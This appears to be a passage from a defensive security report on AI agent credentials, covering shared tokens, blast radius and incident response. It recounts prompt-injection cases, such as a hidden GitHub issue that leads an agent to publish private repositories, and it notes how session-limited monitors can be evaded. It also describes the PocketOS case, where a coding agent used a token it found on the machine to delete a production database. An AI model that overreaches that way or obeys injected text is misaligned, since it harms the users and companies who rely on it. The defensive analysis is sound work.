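Impersonation hides the agent from the receiving system, but the authorization server may have a record of which program requested the token, even if the token names only the user. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some parts of an identity system may have information about the impersonation. A token can also contain a "client_id" field that identifies the program that requested it, but investigators can use this field later only if someone recorded it.

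Device, network and agent logs can fill in more of the story if the company collected them before the incident.

| Route | Device logs | Network logs | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization-wide rights | Which server ran the agent | Whether requests came from that server or from an employee's computer | Which user the agent chose to impersonate, and for what task |
| Logged-in browser | Whether the agent's program or browser extension was active | The website and time, often with the same address for the user and agent | Pages the agent read and buttons it clicked |
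| Developer's local login | Which program started each command | Which cloud service the computer contacted | The developer's instruction, the agent's commands and the results |

Suppose the ticketing system lists the manager as the user who deleted 400 tickets at 3:07 a.m. If the manager's computer was locked but the agent was running and its log contains the deletion requests, the agent probably deleted them. Its log might also show that it had just read an email with hidden instructions. If the computer was off and the requests came from an unfamiliar address, an outsider may have been using the manager's identity. A missing log entry is weaker evidence, because the company may not have logged that activity.

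Network logs alone rarely show whether the agent or the user took an action. Encryption usually hides the contents of a request, so investigators can see that a computer contacted a ticketing system but not whether it created or deleted a ticket. They have to match the time of the request with the ticketing system's log, which is difficult if the clocks differ or the agent and the user were both working at the time.

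The agent's log is often the only record of what the manager asked for and what the agent read before it acted. Microsoft warns that logging only the model's replies is useless for forensics, because a reply such as "I've tidied up the old tickets" doesn't show which tools the agent called or what permissions it used. If the log is in a folder that the manager can edit, an agent acting as the manager may be able to edit it too, so the company should promptly copy entries to a system that neither can change.

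Browser agents are probably the hardest to investigate. The manager and the agent may take turns in the same window, using the same session and IP address. Device logs can show that the agent was active without showing who clicked "Delete". If the vendor kept no record of the agent's clicks, investigators may not be able to tell whether the manager or the agent deleted the tickets.

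## Shared tokens: several agents or people use one credential

When the support agent impersonates the support manager, either of them could have taken each action. A shared token can leave investigators with many more candidates, because several agents, programs or people use the same credential.

Any of the other forms of identity can become shared. This happens to a service account's secret when an engineer copies it into a second program, to a user's personal token when the user also gives it to an agent, and to the tokens from a delegated grant when two agents use them. Sharing leaves the permissions the same but lets more parties use them.

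A credential can become shared without anyone deciding to share it, because an agent that can read a file containing a key can also use the key. Responders should therefore count every person and agent that could have read the credential as a possible holder.

### Bearer tokens and API keys

Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder only has to include it in the request:

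```
POST /tickets HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.example.com
Authorization: Bearer 8fK2vQ...
```

The ticketing system checks that the token is valid and that it allows ticket creation, and a copy passes both checks. API keys usually work the same way. An OAuth access token often expires within an hour, but an API key may have no expiry date, so someone who finds an old copy of the key may still be able to use it years later.

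### How copies spread

An agent's key often starts out in a configuration file. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports that popular setup guides often recommend putting the key directly into the file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them still worked.

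A file that never leaves the engineer's computer is also at risk. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes keys stored in plain text at predictable locations, where malware can easily find them. Other users of the same machine can sometimes read them, and backup software may copy them to the cloud. Moving the key into an environment variable keeps it out of the file, but the agent normally passes that variable to the programs it starts.

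The key can also enter the model's context, the text that the model works from. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key that a user pastes into a chat can be copied into the conversation history, logs, generated code, error messages and the agent's memory, which stores information for later conversations. If several people use the same agent, one of them might later retrieve a key that another pasted in.

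Developers can cause the same problem with a single line of debugging code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities, and found credential leaks or malicious code in 520. Debugging output accounted for 73.5% of the accidental vulnerabilities. Agent frameworks feed a program's printed output back to the model, so a line that prints a key to check that it loaded also puts the key into the conversation.

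Deleting a credential from one place doesn't remove its copies elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that credentials deleted from 107 original code repositories survived in more than 50 forks, which are copies of the repositories that other developers maintain. Only revoking a credential makes all of its copies useless.

The Shai-Hulud 2 attack spread through software packages and stole credentials from the machines that installed them. On 6,943 compromised machines, GitGuardian counted 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 different secrets, an average of about nine per secret. These figures aren't specific to AI agents, because more than half of the machines were automated build servers and the secrets belonged to all kinds of software.

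### Permissions for the neediest holder

The support agent shares its key with a nightly reporting script and two engineers. The agent creates tickets, the script exports them, and the engineers sometimes delete them. The shared key has to allow all three actions, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can also export and delete tickets.

The permissions on a shared key tend to grow. If an engineer needs to change user accounts, the quickest fix is to add that permission to the existing key, which also gives it to every agent and script that uses the key. Removing a permission takes longer, because someone has to check that none of the key's holders depends on it.

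Ganesan describes a 2025 incident that shows the danger of a broad token. An attacker posted an issue, a kind of bug report, with hidden instructions in a public GitHub repository. A user's agent read the issue and followed the instructions, reading the user's private repositories and publishing their contents. The agent could do this because a single token covered every repository the user could reach. A token limited to the public repository would have kept the agent from reading the private ones.

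### One log entry, several possible authors

If someone uses the shared key to delete a ticket, the ticketing system might record this:

```
03:07:12  key=helpdesk-main  action=delete_ticket  ticket=4821
```

If an agent, a script and two engineers share a token, any of them could have sent a given request, and so could someone who stole the token. The sender's IP address may narrow the list of possible senders, but it won't distinguish the agent from the script if both run on the same server. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that sharing secrets among several agents makes actions harder to trace and permissions harder to keep narrow.

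Sharing also makes misuse harder to notice. An export at 3 a.m. would look odd from an agent that only opens tickets, but it is normal for a reporting script that uses the same token. A connection from an unfamiliar address could come from a thief or from an engineer working at a hotel. Even after the team confirms a theft, the log can't show whose copy the thief took, so the team may issue a new token without having fixed the leak.

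### Why responders delay replacing a shared key

Revoking a shared key cuts off all its holders at once. If an agent, a nightly report and several engineers use the same key for the ticketing system, the agent can't open new tickets, the report fails, and the engineers lose access while they are trying to investigate. If nobody has a list of the holders, the team can't predict what else will stop working.

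A responder may therefore want to wait until morning, when more people can deal with the disruption, but the attacker keeps access in the meantime. Concern about disruption may help explain why most of the leaked secrets from 2022 that GitGuardian retested still worked, although some owners may never have known about the leak.

A company can prepare by recording who holds each shared key and what would stop working without it. This also tends to reveal which holders could have had their own key from the start.

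### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) is the founder's account, written about 30 hours later. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database.

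The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume. It found the token it needed in an unrelated file on the user's machine. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent one request with it, and Railway deleted the volume immediately. Crane says this took nine seconds. Neither account mentions an attacker.

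#### What the token allowed

The token gave access to everything in the account, across every workspace. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of this and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited access. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment already existed, but admits that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

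Crane's claim about every token therefore seems too broad, but the complaint behind it holds up. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work. He describes limits on particular permissions only for OAuth, which Railway intends for outside applications. A token for the staging environment alone should have been unable to delete the production database, but one for the production project might still have been able to, even though PocketOS only wanted to manage domains.

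#### What PocketOS lost and recovered

The deletion also appeared to destroy the backups. Crane understood that Railway kept them in the same volume, and restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

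Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports an apparently full recovery. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the regular backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. PocketOS's customers were still without their recent bookings for a day or more.

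#### What Railway changed

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them. The company extended this delay to its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised to review how it presents the different kinds of token.

A delay in revoking a shared token helps whoever is misusing it, whether an agent, an employee or a thief. Revoking the token works even if the company never finds all the copies, but a thief keeps any data they have already taken.

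#### What the case shows about sharing

PocketOS never meant to share this token with the agent, which found it in a file. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly like one from a command-line tool or an automated deployment, so no one could tell from the request that an agent had sent it. PocketOS knew because it could question the agent afterwards.

The agent's reply listed the safety rules it had broken, and Crane presents this as a confession. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterward that doesn't match what led to the action. The command and the token's permissions are firmer evidence, and both companies agree on those.

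The token's permissions were too broad when PocketOS created it, so the case doesn't show a token gaining permissions as more people or agents share it. Neither account discusses delays in replacing a shared credential.

### One credential per agent

Giving each holder its own credential removes all three problems. The support agent's key would allow it only to create tickets, responders could tell its actions from the script's in the log, and they could revoke the key without stopping the engineers' work.

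Separate credentials only help if the agent can't read the other ones. If PocketOS had given its coding agent a separate token for staging, the domain token would still have been on the same machine, where the agent could have found it. A company also has to remove old keys from the places an agent can search, or run the agent in a container or user account that holds only its own key. ASD's ACSC recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, which also makes forgotten copies harmless.

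Railway's hosted MCP server has the user sign in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may reach. The agent receives short-lived tokens and stores none on disk. It can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project or at the wrong time, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

### Credential brokers

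A credential broker is a program that holds a secret, such as a key, and uses it to make requests for the agent. The support agent would ask the broker to open a ticket with a given title and description. The broker would add the key, send the request to the ticketing system and return the result, so the agent would never have a copy of the key to leak.

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker the company makes, in September 2026. In one experiment, code in the agent's sandbox sent GitHub a request without a credential. The vault added the token on the way, and GitHub accepted the request.

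In two experiments, the code searched for credentials in its environment variables, in 12 common storage locations and in its own outgoing request, and found none. It also contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, to test whether the vault would attach a token to a request for the wrong destination, and the vault attached none. All 16 security checks passed, but the vendor chose them, and they didn't cover redirects or an attacker who controls an approved destination.

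One connection failed because the vault put the key in a header, but the service expected it in the web address. The failure leaked nothing, but it shows that a company still has to configure and test each connection.

A broker also makes a shared key easier to replace. If the outside service issues only one key, the company can change it in the broker without updating the agents. The service's log would still show a single key, but the broker could record which agent made each request if each agent identifies itself to the broker separately.

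The broker also becomes a valuable target, because an attacker who breaks into it may get the keys of every agent that depends on it. Kenney and colleagues cite the example of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, which disclosed in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets it stored for its users' applications.

#### What a broker still allows

Hiding a key doesn't reduce its permissions. Kenney and colleagues scored several risks with and without the vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the vendor's judgments, but the difference makes sense because a hijacked agent doesn't need to see the key if the broker will carry out the harmful request.

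The broker therefore needs its own rules about which requests to accept. A broker that held the PocketOS token and allowed only changes to domains would have blocked the deletion of the volume. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests a broker of this kind, which gives each agent a short-lived token with reduced permissions and checks every tool call. The broker stopped four attacks, including token theft, that succeeded against an ordinary setup. A fully hijacked agent could still do anything its reduced token allowed.

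*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual arrangement "authorization by exposure", because allowing an agent to act means giving it a reusable secret. In the paper's protocol, the agent proposes one exact operation, the user signs an approval for it, and a custodian that holds the secret carries out only that operation. If a hijacked support agent proposed deleting every ticket, the custodian would not carry it out without the user's signature.

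The protocol adds less than a millisecond of computing time to each call. A person takes much longer to read and approve each request, and a user who approves by reflex would sign a harmful one too.

### Tokens bound to a key

A company can also make a stolen copy of a token useless by binding the token to a cryptographic key that only the rightful client holds. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out one way to do this. For the support agent, it would work as follows:

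1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When the software asks for an access token, it sends the public key with a short signed statement called a proof. The authorization server ties the token to that public key.
3. The software signs a new proof for every request to the ticketing system.
4. The ticketing system checks the signature and confirms that the token belongs to the same key. If either check fails, it refuses the request.

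Leaving out the header and signature, a proof for creating a ticket might look like this:

```json
{
  "jti": "q7Zt-unique-id",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://tickets.example.com/tickets",
  "iat": 1796462042,
  "ath": "hash-of-the-access-token"
}
```

Each proof contains a unique ID, the type of request, the address, the time and a hash (fingerprint) of the access token. Someone who copies the token from a log can't sign a new proof without the private key. An old proof is also of little use, because it applies to one address and the system can reject it as expired or already used.

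An attacker who can run code inside the client might sign proofs with future dates and take them away along with the token. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a value the attacker can't predict.

Mutual TLS does a similar job through the encrypted connection. The agent and the service each present a certificate when they connect. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* describes how to bind an access token to the client's certificate, so that the service can check that the client using the token is the one it was issued to. ASD's ACSC recommends mutual TLS for calls between agents and from agents to services. Mutual TLS suits an agent on a company server that already has a certificate. Client certificates are awkward to use in browser applications, and Fett and colleagues designed DPoP partly for those.

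#### Protecting the private key

Binding a token to a private key helps only if the key is harder to copy than the token. If the engineers keep both in the same configuration file, anyone who copies the file can use the token. In the Drift breach, the attacker took tokens from the vendor's cloud environment. Binding would have prevented the attacker from using those tokens elsewhere only if the attacker couldn't also take or use the private keys.

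Secure hardware can hold a key that no program can copy. Ganesan proposes using such keys for agents, with a separate key for each service and a person's approval for high-risk actions. Ganesan has not yet built a full version. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked the hardware for a signature, so malware on the same computer might get a request signed without obtaining the key. Ganesan's design tries to refuse requests from programs it didn't start.

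The PocketOS agent was already on the user's machine, so if Railway had bound the domain token to a key in an ordinary file, the agent might have found the key too. If only Railway's command-line tool could use the key, the agent's direct request would have failed, but the agent might have been able to run the tool instead.

#### When someone deceives the rightful agent

According to Fett and colleagues, DPoP cannot solve a closely related problem, in which an attacker runs malicious code inside a browser application and uses the application's signing key without stealing it. They write that there is "most likely no feasible defense" at this level except to keep such code out.

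The same problem arises when an agent is deceived, even if no malicious code is running. If a stranger's email leads the support agent to copy customers' messages into a public ticket, the agent's own software signs the request with the right key. The proof covers the request's address and type but not the ticket's contents, so the ticketing system accepts the ticket like any other.

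## How far the same compromise reaches under each identity

An attacker who steals a mail agent's credential might gain access to one employee's mailbox or to every mailbox in the company, depending on the identity the agent uses. We can compare the four forms of identity by the blast radius of a compromise, which is the set of resource-and-action pairs the attacker can use before containment. For example, reading the support mailbox is one pair, and deleting mail from it is another.

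The set includes actions that the agent's job never required. tianpan.co's *Agent Credential Blast Radius*, a personal blog post, describes an agent that only needs to schedule a meeting but holds a credential that could delete the entire calendar.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which covers only what a compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorization decision. This helps in judging a design with frequent approvals. In an incident, responders also have to count what the attacker reaches after that decision, for example if a hurried employee approved the request.

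### Five quantities to track

- **Reach** is the set of resources that the credential opens, such as mailboxes. It should include whatever the agent's tool servers can open, because they can use the full scope of the credentials they hold, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out.
- **Permitted actions** are what the attacker can do with each resource, such as read, send or delete.
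- **Time** runs from the compromise until the last system stops accepting the credential. It includes the residual window, which is the delay between the decision to revoke access and the moment that decision takes effect everywhere.
- **Onward access** is what the attacker gains from passwords, keys and tokens found along the way.
- **Disruption** is the legitimate work that the response itself stops.

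To estimate how much further an attacker could get, a team adds the permissions of every secret within the attacker's reach, searches the newly opened systems for more secrets, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. An agent can also gain access through a purchase. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud machine. The order and payment pass every check, but the machine comes with an administrator credential, which a refund would not destroy.

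A team can measure some of the disruption in advance. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* recommends first running agent-blocking policies in report-only mode to see what they would affect.

Attribution doesn't belong in this list because a name in a log doesn't change what a credential permits. It does affect how long the investigation takes. If the team waits to learn who acted before cutting off access, the attacker can keep using that access in the meantime.

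### Potential and confirmed damage

Blast radius measures the damage the attacker could have done. Even with good logs, this can be much larger than the confirmed damage, which is what the evidence shows the attacker did.

Microsoft 365 logs the ID of each message that someone opens individually. When a desktop version of Outlook downloads a folder, however, Microsoft 365 logs only the folder, and an attacker can read the downloaded mail offline without creating more log entries. Microsoft tells investigators to assume that every message in such a folder is compromised.

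Logging has had other gaps. NVISO's *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025) explained that more than 1,000 mail-access events in 24 hours made logging pause for the next 24 hours, so investigators had to assume the attacker had read the entire mailbox. Microsoft's instructions no longer mention this pause.

Potential damage can have legal consequences even if nobody confirms that it occurred. Microsoft notes that organizations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, must report a breach unless they can prove that the attacker didn't expose patient information.

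### The reach of each form as a set

```
Service account     P
Delegated grants    (U1 ∩ S1) ∪ (U2 ∩ S2) ∪ ...   one term per stolen grant
Impersonation       U1 ∪ U2 ∪ ...                 one term per user the agent can act as
Shared token        T
```

P is everything the account's roles allow, and T is everything the shared token allows. U1 is the first user's rights, and S1 is the scope that user approved. The symbol ∩ means what two sets have in common, and ∪ means everything in either set. With domain-wide delegation, the scopes the administrator approved also limit what the agent can do as each user.

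The same permission can expose very different sets of data, depending on whether an application uses its own identity or acts for a user. In Microsoft's example, Files.Read.All lets an application with its own identity read every file in the organization, but if a user named Tom delegates the permission, the application can read only the files Tom can access.

These sets apply to a stolen credential. An attacker who only deceives the agent still has to work through its tools.

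### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a mail agent serves 200 staff who have 5,000 messages each, or 1,000,000 in total. An attacker steals the agent's credential, reads 50 messages a second, and loses access after 60 minutes. The attacker can read at most 50 × 3,600 = 180,000 messages.

With one employee's delegated grant, the attacker can read all 5,000 available messages in 100 seconds. If the agent's vendor stores grants from 30 employees and loses them all, as Drift lost its customers' tokens, the attacker can read 150,000 messages in 50 minutes. With a service account that can read every mailbox, the attacker has time to read only 180,000 of the 1,000,000 messages in the hour.

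Organization-wide impersonation has the same reading limit, but in this example the administrator has also approved a scope for sending, so the attacker could write to the payroll department as the chief executive. In the last case, six agents share a token that can read every mailbox. The attacker can read no more than with the service account, but revoking the token also interrupts the other five agents' services.

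| Stolen credential | Mailboxes in reach | Messages read in 60 minutes | Time to read everything | Can send mail | Other services interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One delegated grant | 1 | 5,000 | 100 seconds | No | 0 |
| Vendor's store of 30 grants | 30 | 150,000 | 50 minutes | No | 0 |
| Service account for every mailbox | 200 | 180,000 | 5 hours 33 minutes | No | 0 |
| Organization-wide impersonation | 200 | 180,000 | 5 hours 33 minutes | As anyone | 0 |
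| Token shared by six agents | 200 | 180,000 | 5 hours 33 minutes | No | 5 |

The table leaves out onward access, which depends on what the messages contain. It can be large even with one grant. The Vercel breach, for example, began with access that a single employee had granted.

### When the ranking changes

The number of messages read is the smaller of 50 times the number of seconds and 5,000 times the number of mailboxes. The ranking therefore depends on when the team contains the compromise.

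| Contained after | One grant | 30 grants | Every mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 minutes | 5,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 60 minutes | 5,000 | 150,000 | 180,000 |
| 6 hours | 5,000 | 150,000 | 1,000,000 |

For the first 100 seconds, all the forms of identity expose the same number of messages. The 30 grants and the service account continue to expose equal numbers until minute 50, when the attacker has read everything the grants can open.

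The order can also reverse if the team finds one compromise sooner than another. Suppose it disables the service account after 10 minutes but would need an hour to learn that a vendor had lost the 30 grants. The attacker would read 30,000 messages through the account and 150,000 through the grants, although the account can open far more mailboxes.

The blog post at tianpan.co proposes credentials that last 60 seconds and work for a single action on a single resource. At 50 messages a second, even a 60-second token for a whole mailbox would expose at most 3,000 messages, provided the attacker couldn't obtain another token.

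Changing the scope can matter more than changing the form of identity. If an administrator restricts the service account to 20 mailboxes, a compromise exposes at most 100,000 messages, fewer than with the 30 grants. If the agent needs only the support mailbox, its service account can have access as narrow as one employee's grant. A single grant from an administrator who can open every mailbox could expose as much as the unrestricted service account if the grant's scope covers other people's mail. If the administrator doesn't approve sending, impersonation adds no extra danger in this example.

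### Reading speed under real limits

The example fixes the attacker's speed at 50 messages a second, regardless of how many mailboxes are open. That rate matches an older per-user Gmail limit, which Nylas' *Gmail Quota exceeded error / 429 response* gives as 250 quota units a second, at 5 units per message.

Google now lists a limit of 6,000 units a minute for each user. Each message uses 20 units, so a user can reach 5 messages a second. A project, usually one developer's application, can use 1,200,000 units a minute, or 1,000 messages a second. According to Nylas, these limits took effect for new projects on May 1, 2026, while projects that had used Gmail in the preceding six months keep their old limits for now.

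Under the new limits, an attacker can read faster by opening more mailboxes at once. Reading one mailbox takes 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Reading 30 in parallel takes the same time, as does reading all 200, which uses exactly the project's limit of 1,000 messages a second. The attacker could therefore copy all 1,000,000 of the company's messages in that time, while the example allowed only 180,000 in an hour. Containment after 10 minutes would limit the loss to 3,000 messages through one grant, 90,000 through 30 grants, and 600,000 with access to every mailbox.

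Google also states that it treats a service account's calls as coming from a single account, which could reverse the ranking. If this limited the attacker to 5 messages a second across all mailboxes, the service account would expose 18,000 messages in an hour, far fewer than the 30 grants would. A company should test which limit applies to its own agent before relying on one.

Microsoft applies Outlook's limits separately to each combination of application and mailbox, so reaching the limit for one mailbox doesn't slow access to another. An application can make up to 10,000 requests to a mailbox in 10 minutes, with no more than four running at once. If each request fetched one message in less than about half a second, an attacker could read all 200 mailboxes within 10 minutes.

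A company could set a much lower limit for its own agent. At one message a second in total, the attacker would get 3,600 messages in the hour under every form of identity. The limit would also slow the agent's legitimate bulk work, such as searching old mail.

### The chance of a compromise

The risk from a credential depends on how likely it is to be stolen as well as on what it exposes. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, account for both by multiplying each credential's chance of compromise over a fixed period by the total importance of the services it exposes, then adding up the results.

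Suppose every credential in the mail example has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and every mailbox matters equally. The expected loss is 0.01 × 200 = 2 mailboxes, whether one credential opens all 200 or each mailbox has its own grant stored in a different place. But with separate grants, the company has about an 87% chance of losing at least one mailbox, if the thefts are independent, while the single credential gives it a 1% chance of losing all of them.

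A company that can survive a small leak but not a total one should prefer the separate grants. They help little if one vendor stores them all, because a single theft can then expose every mailbox.

Taipale and Lainio also tested dividing services among separate credential issuers, so that a compromised issuer exposes only its own group. This reduced the mean expected impact by up to 36% compared with a single group. They used synthetic risk figures, so the result is better evidence for the method than for the size of the reduction.

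### Own identity, borrowed identity or both

The case for giving an agent its own identity is strongest when it works overnight or handles many people's data. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* describes delegated access as usually a poor choice for automation without a signed-in user, and possibly for backups. With a separate identity, the company can set one limit on the agent's permissions that applies no matter who instructs it. Microsoft also blocks some high-risk permissions for all agent identities, which protects against an administrator's mistake. For systems that require a user account, Microsoft offers one that belongs to the agent, so the agent doesn't have to pose as an employee.

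Separate identities don't always have separate credentials. In Microsoft's system, each agent identity has its own permissions, but its credentials belong to a "blueprint" that several agents can share. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that if the blueprint's credentials are compromised, every agent under it may be affected. An attacker could then gain the combined permissions of all those agents, even though each has its own name in the logs.

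Borrowing the user's access makes most sense when the agent works on that user's own mail and files. The company has already decided what each employee may open, and an agent with borrowed access is bound by those decisions without anyone having to recreate them. Borrowed access also gave the lowest figure in the worked example, 5,000 messages, assuming the employee has ordinary rights and only one grant is stolen.

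Ibrahim and Li argue that an agent should have its own identity but act only under a user's delegation, and that the system should check each action against both. If A is the set of the agent's own permissions, the reach of one grant becomes A ∩ U ∩ S, which can't be larger than any of the three sets. This would block both the finance director's request for payroll records and the temporary worker's request for other people's tickets.

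Unlike a workload identity, a delegated identity also traces the agent's authority back to a person or organization, as Otsuka and colleagues explain. A program can carry both. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how an agent identity can act for a signed-in user who has consented.

If an agent carries both identities, the receiving service has to enforce both sets of limits. Ibrahim and Li's rule also makes unattended work awkward, because an agent running overnight would need a delegation that stays valid while the user sleeps. A vendor that stores many such delegations recreates the risk seen with the 30 stolen grants.

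Combined identity is therefore the better choice when a person starts the work and the systems support it. A separate identity with narrow permissions suits an agent that works unattended. This judgment is based on how the permissions combine, not on measured losses from real incidents.

The choice also affects agents that pass work to other agents. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that delegation need not enlarge the blast radius. At each handover, a system outside the model gives the new agent only the permissions that both its role and the previous agent allow. The new agent also inherits what remains of a budget for potential damage after earlier agents have used their share. Its maximum reach is therefore a subset of the previous agent's.

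Several agents can together do more than the user allowed, even if each stays within its own limit. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and authorizes two other agents to buy one each, so together those two can buy two items. The system can prevent this by reserving the single purchase for one of them before either places an order.

### When separately harmless actions combine

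A list of resource-and-action pairs can understate the danger, because an agent allowed to read confidential documents and email outsiders can combine these permissions to leak the documents. None of the four forms of identity prevents this by itself.

Muruaga's system has a list of forbidden combinations and checks each new action against what the agent has already done in the session. Zhu and Wang suggest a stricter rule for some tasks, under which an agent may have permission to read sensitive data or to publish, but never both.

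Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, so that the test did not rely on the model to resist attacks. Across simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the system, depending on the task, and in none with it. On a separate benchmark, the system blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of those attacks succeeded.

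The defense was much weaker against attacks that needed only one permitted action, and 60.4% of the benchmark's direct-harm attacks still worked. It also lowered the agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points when Muruaga simulated a person approving sensitive actions and by 13.9 points without those approvals. The system keeps no memory between sessions, so an attacker can evade it by having the agent read the documents in one session and send them in another.

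*ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise found combinations of calls harder to control than single calls. The main burden was writing and testing the rules, since checking them took very little computing time.

Even a correct rule may not reach the system that has to enforce it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service would accept this credential for a message to Bob because it never received the restriction.

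Some violations don't show up in any single session. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when someone is busy but not why. If the reason affects which free times the assistant offers, each offer looks harmless, and the leak appears only when someone compares sessions with different reasons. The paper proves that a monitor looking at one session at a time can't catch such leaks without also raising false alarms.

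## Containing a compromised agent and restoring it

An attacker can copy more data the longer they have access, so a security team has to act quickly. The team also has to choose a measure that fits the incident, because a measure that stops one kind of incident can leave another running.

### Three causes of an agent incident

If a thief is using the agent's stolen credential from another computer, stopping the agent won't stop the thief. Google Cloud warns that copied tokens keep working even after the attacker loses access to the machine they came from, so the team has to invalidate the credential itself.

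An attacker who injects instructions into an agent doesn't need to steal its credential, because the agent itself misuses it. Replacing the credential achieves little if the platform automatically issues the new one to the same agent. AWS, for example, lets an administrator deny every session of a role that began before a chosen time. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the denial doesn't apply to anyone who assumes the role afterwards, so the agent could start a new session and continue following the injected instructions. The team has to stop the agent and remove those instructions.

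An agent can cause an incident through its own error, with no attacker involved, as when PocketOS's coding agent deleted a database. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. The fault lies in the agent's goal, tools or permissions, and it can recur if the agent restarts unchanged. Agents can respond differently to identical prompts, so one rerun without the error doesn't prove that the fault is gone.

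The logs often suggest the likely cause. Requests from an unfamiliar address that don't appear in the agent's own log suggest credential theft. If the requests do appear there, investigators should look at what the agent read just before making them. The causes can overlap, since a deceived agent may have pasted its key into a public ticket. Until the team knows the cause, it should stop the agent and disable its credentials.

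### The order of the response

Microsoft sets out four stages for agents registered in Entra: detect, respond, investigate and recover. It puts disabling the agent before the investigation. A fuller sequence that suits any agent has eight steps:

1. Identify every identity the agent uses.
2. Stop the agent and whatever starts it.
3. Preserve evidence that would otherwise disappear.
4. Cut off access in the way that each identity requires.
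5. Find any sub-agents and credentials the agent created.
6. Replace the secrets it could read.
7. Undo its changes.
8. Restore it with clean memory and narrower permissions.

Repairs come late because they may not last if the team makes them too early. An agent that still has access can delete restored tickets again. An attacker who has hidden a second key can read the new passwords as soon as the team stores them.

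#### Identities and triggers

The support agent might read mail through the manager's OAuth grant, create tickets with a shared key and save its notes under a service account. If the team disables only the identity named in the alert, the agent can still use the other two. The owner should therefore keep a list of every identity the agent uses. If there is no list, the team should stop the agent first and make one afterwards.

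A search for agents can miss some of them. Microsoft says earlier versions of its Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry products may have registered agents as ordinary applications. A block on all agent identities wouldn't cover those agents.

The team has to stop the running program and pause anything that could start it again, which may include a schedule, a new message such as an email, or a request from another agent. It also has to deal with queued work. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after the agent that gave it the work has changed its plan.

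#### Evidence that disappears

The model's context may be the only record of the instruction the agent followed. Other short-lived evidence includes the program's memory, its temporary files, its open connections and the list of sub-agents still running. Shutting down a container can erase all of this. If the platform allows it, the team should instead pause the agent, so that it can't overwrite the evidence, and then take a snapshot. The snapshot may contain working credentials, so few people should be able to open it.

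Responders must cut off access before collecting evidence if a thief may have a copy of the credential, data is still leaving, or the team can't pause the agent. A thief can keep using the credential while investigators copy memory.

A team loses little evidence if it contains a compromised agent by disabling its identity instead of deleting it. Disabling an agent in Entra keeps its identity and metadata. In Google Cloud, a deny policy can similarly block a service account while investigators examine it.

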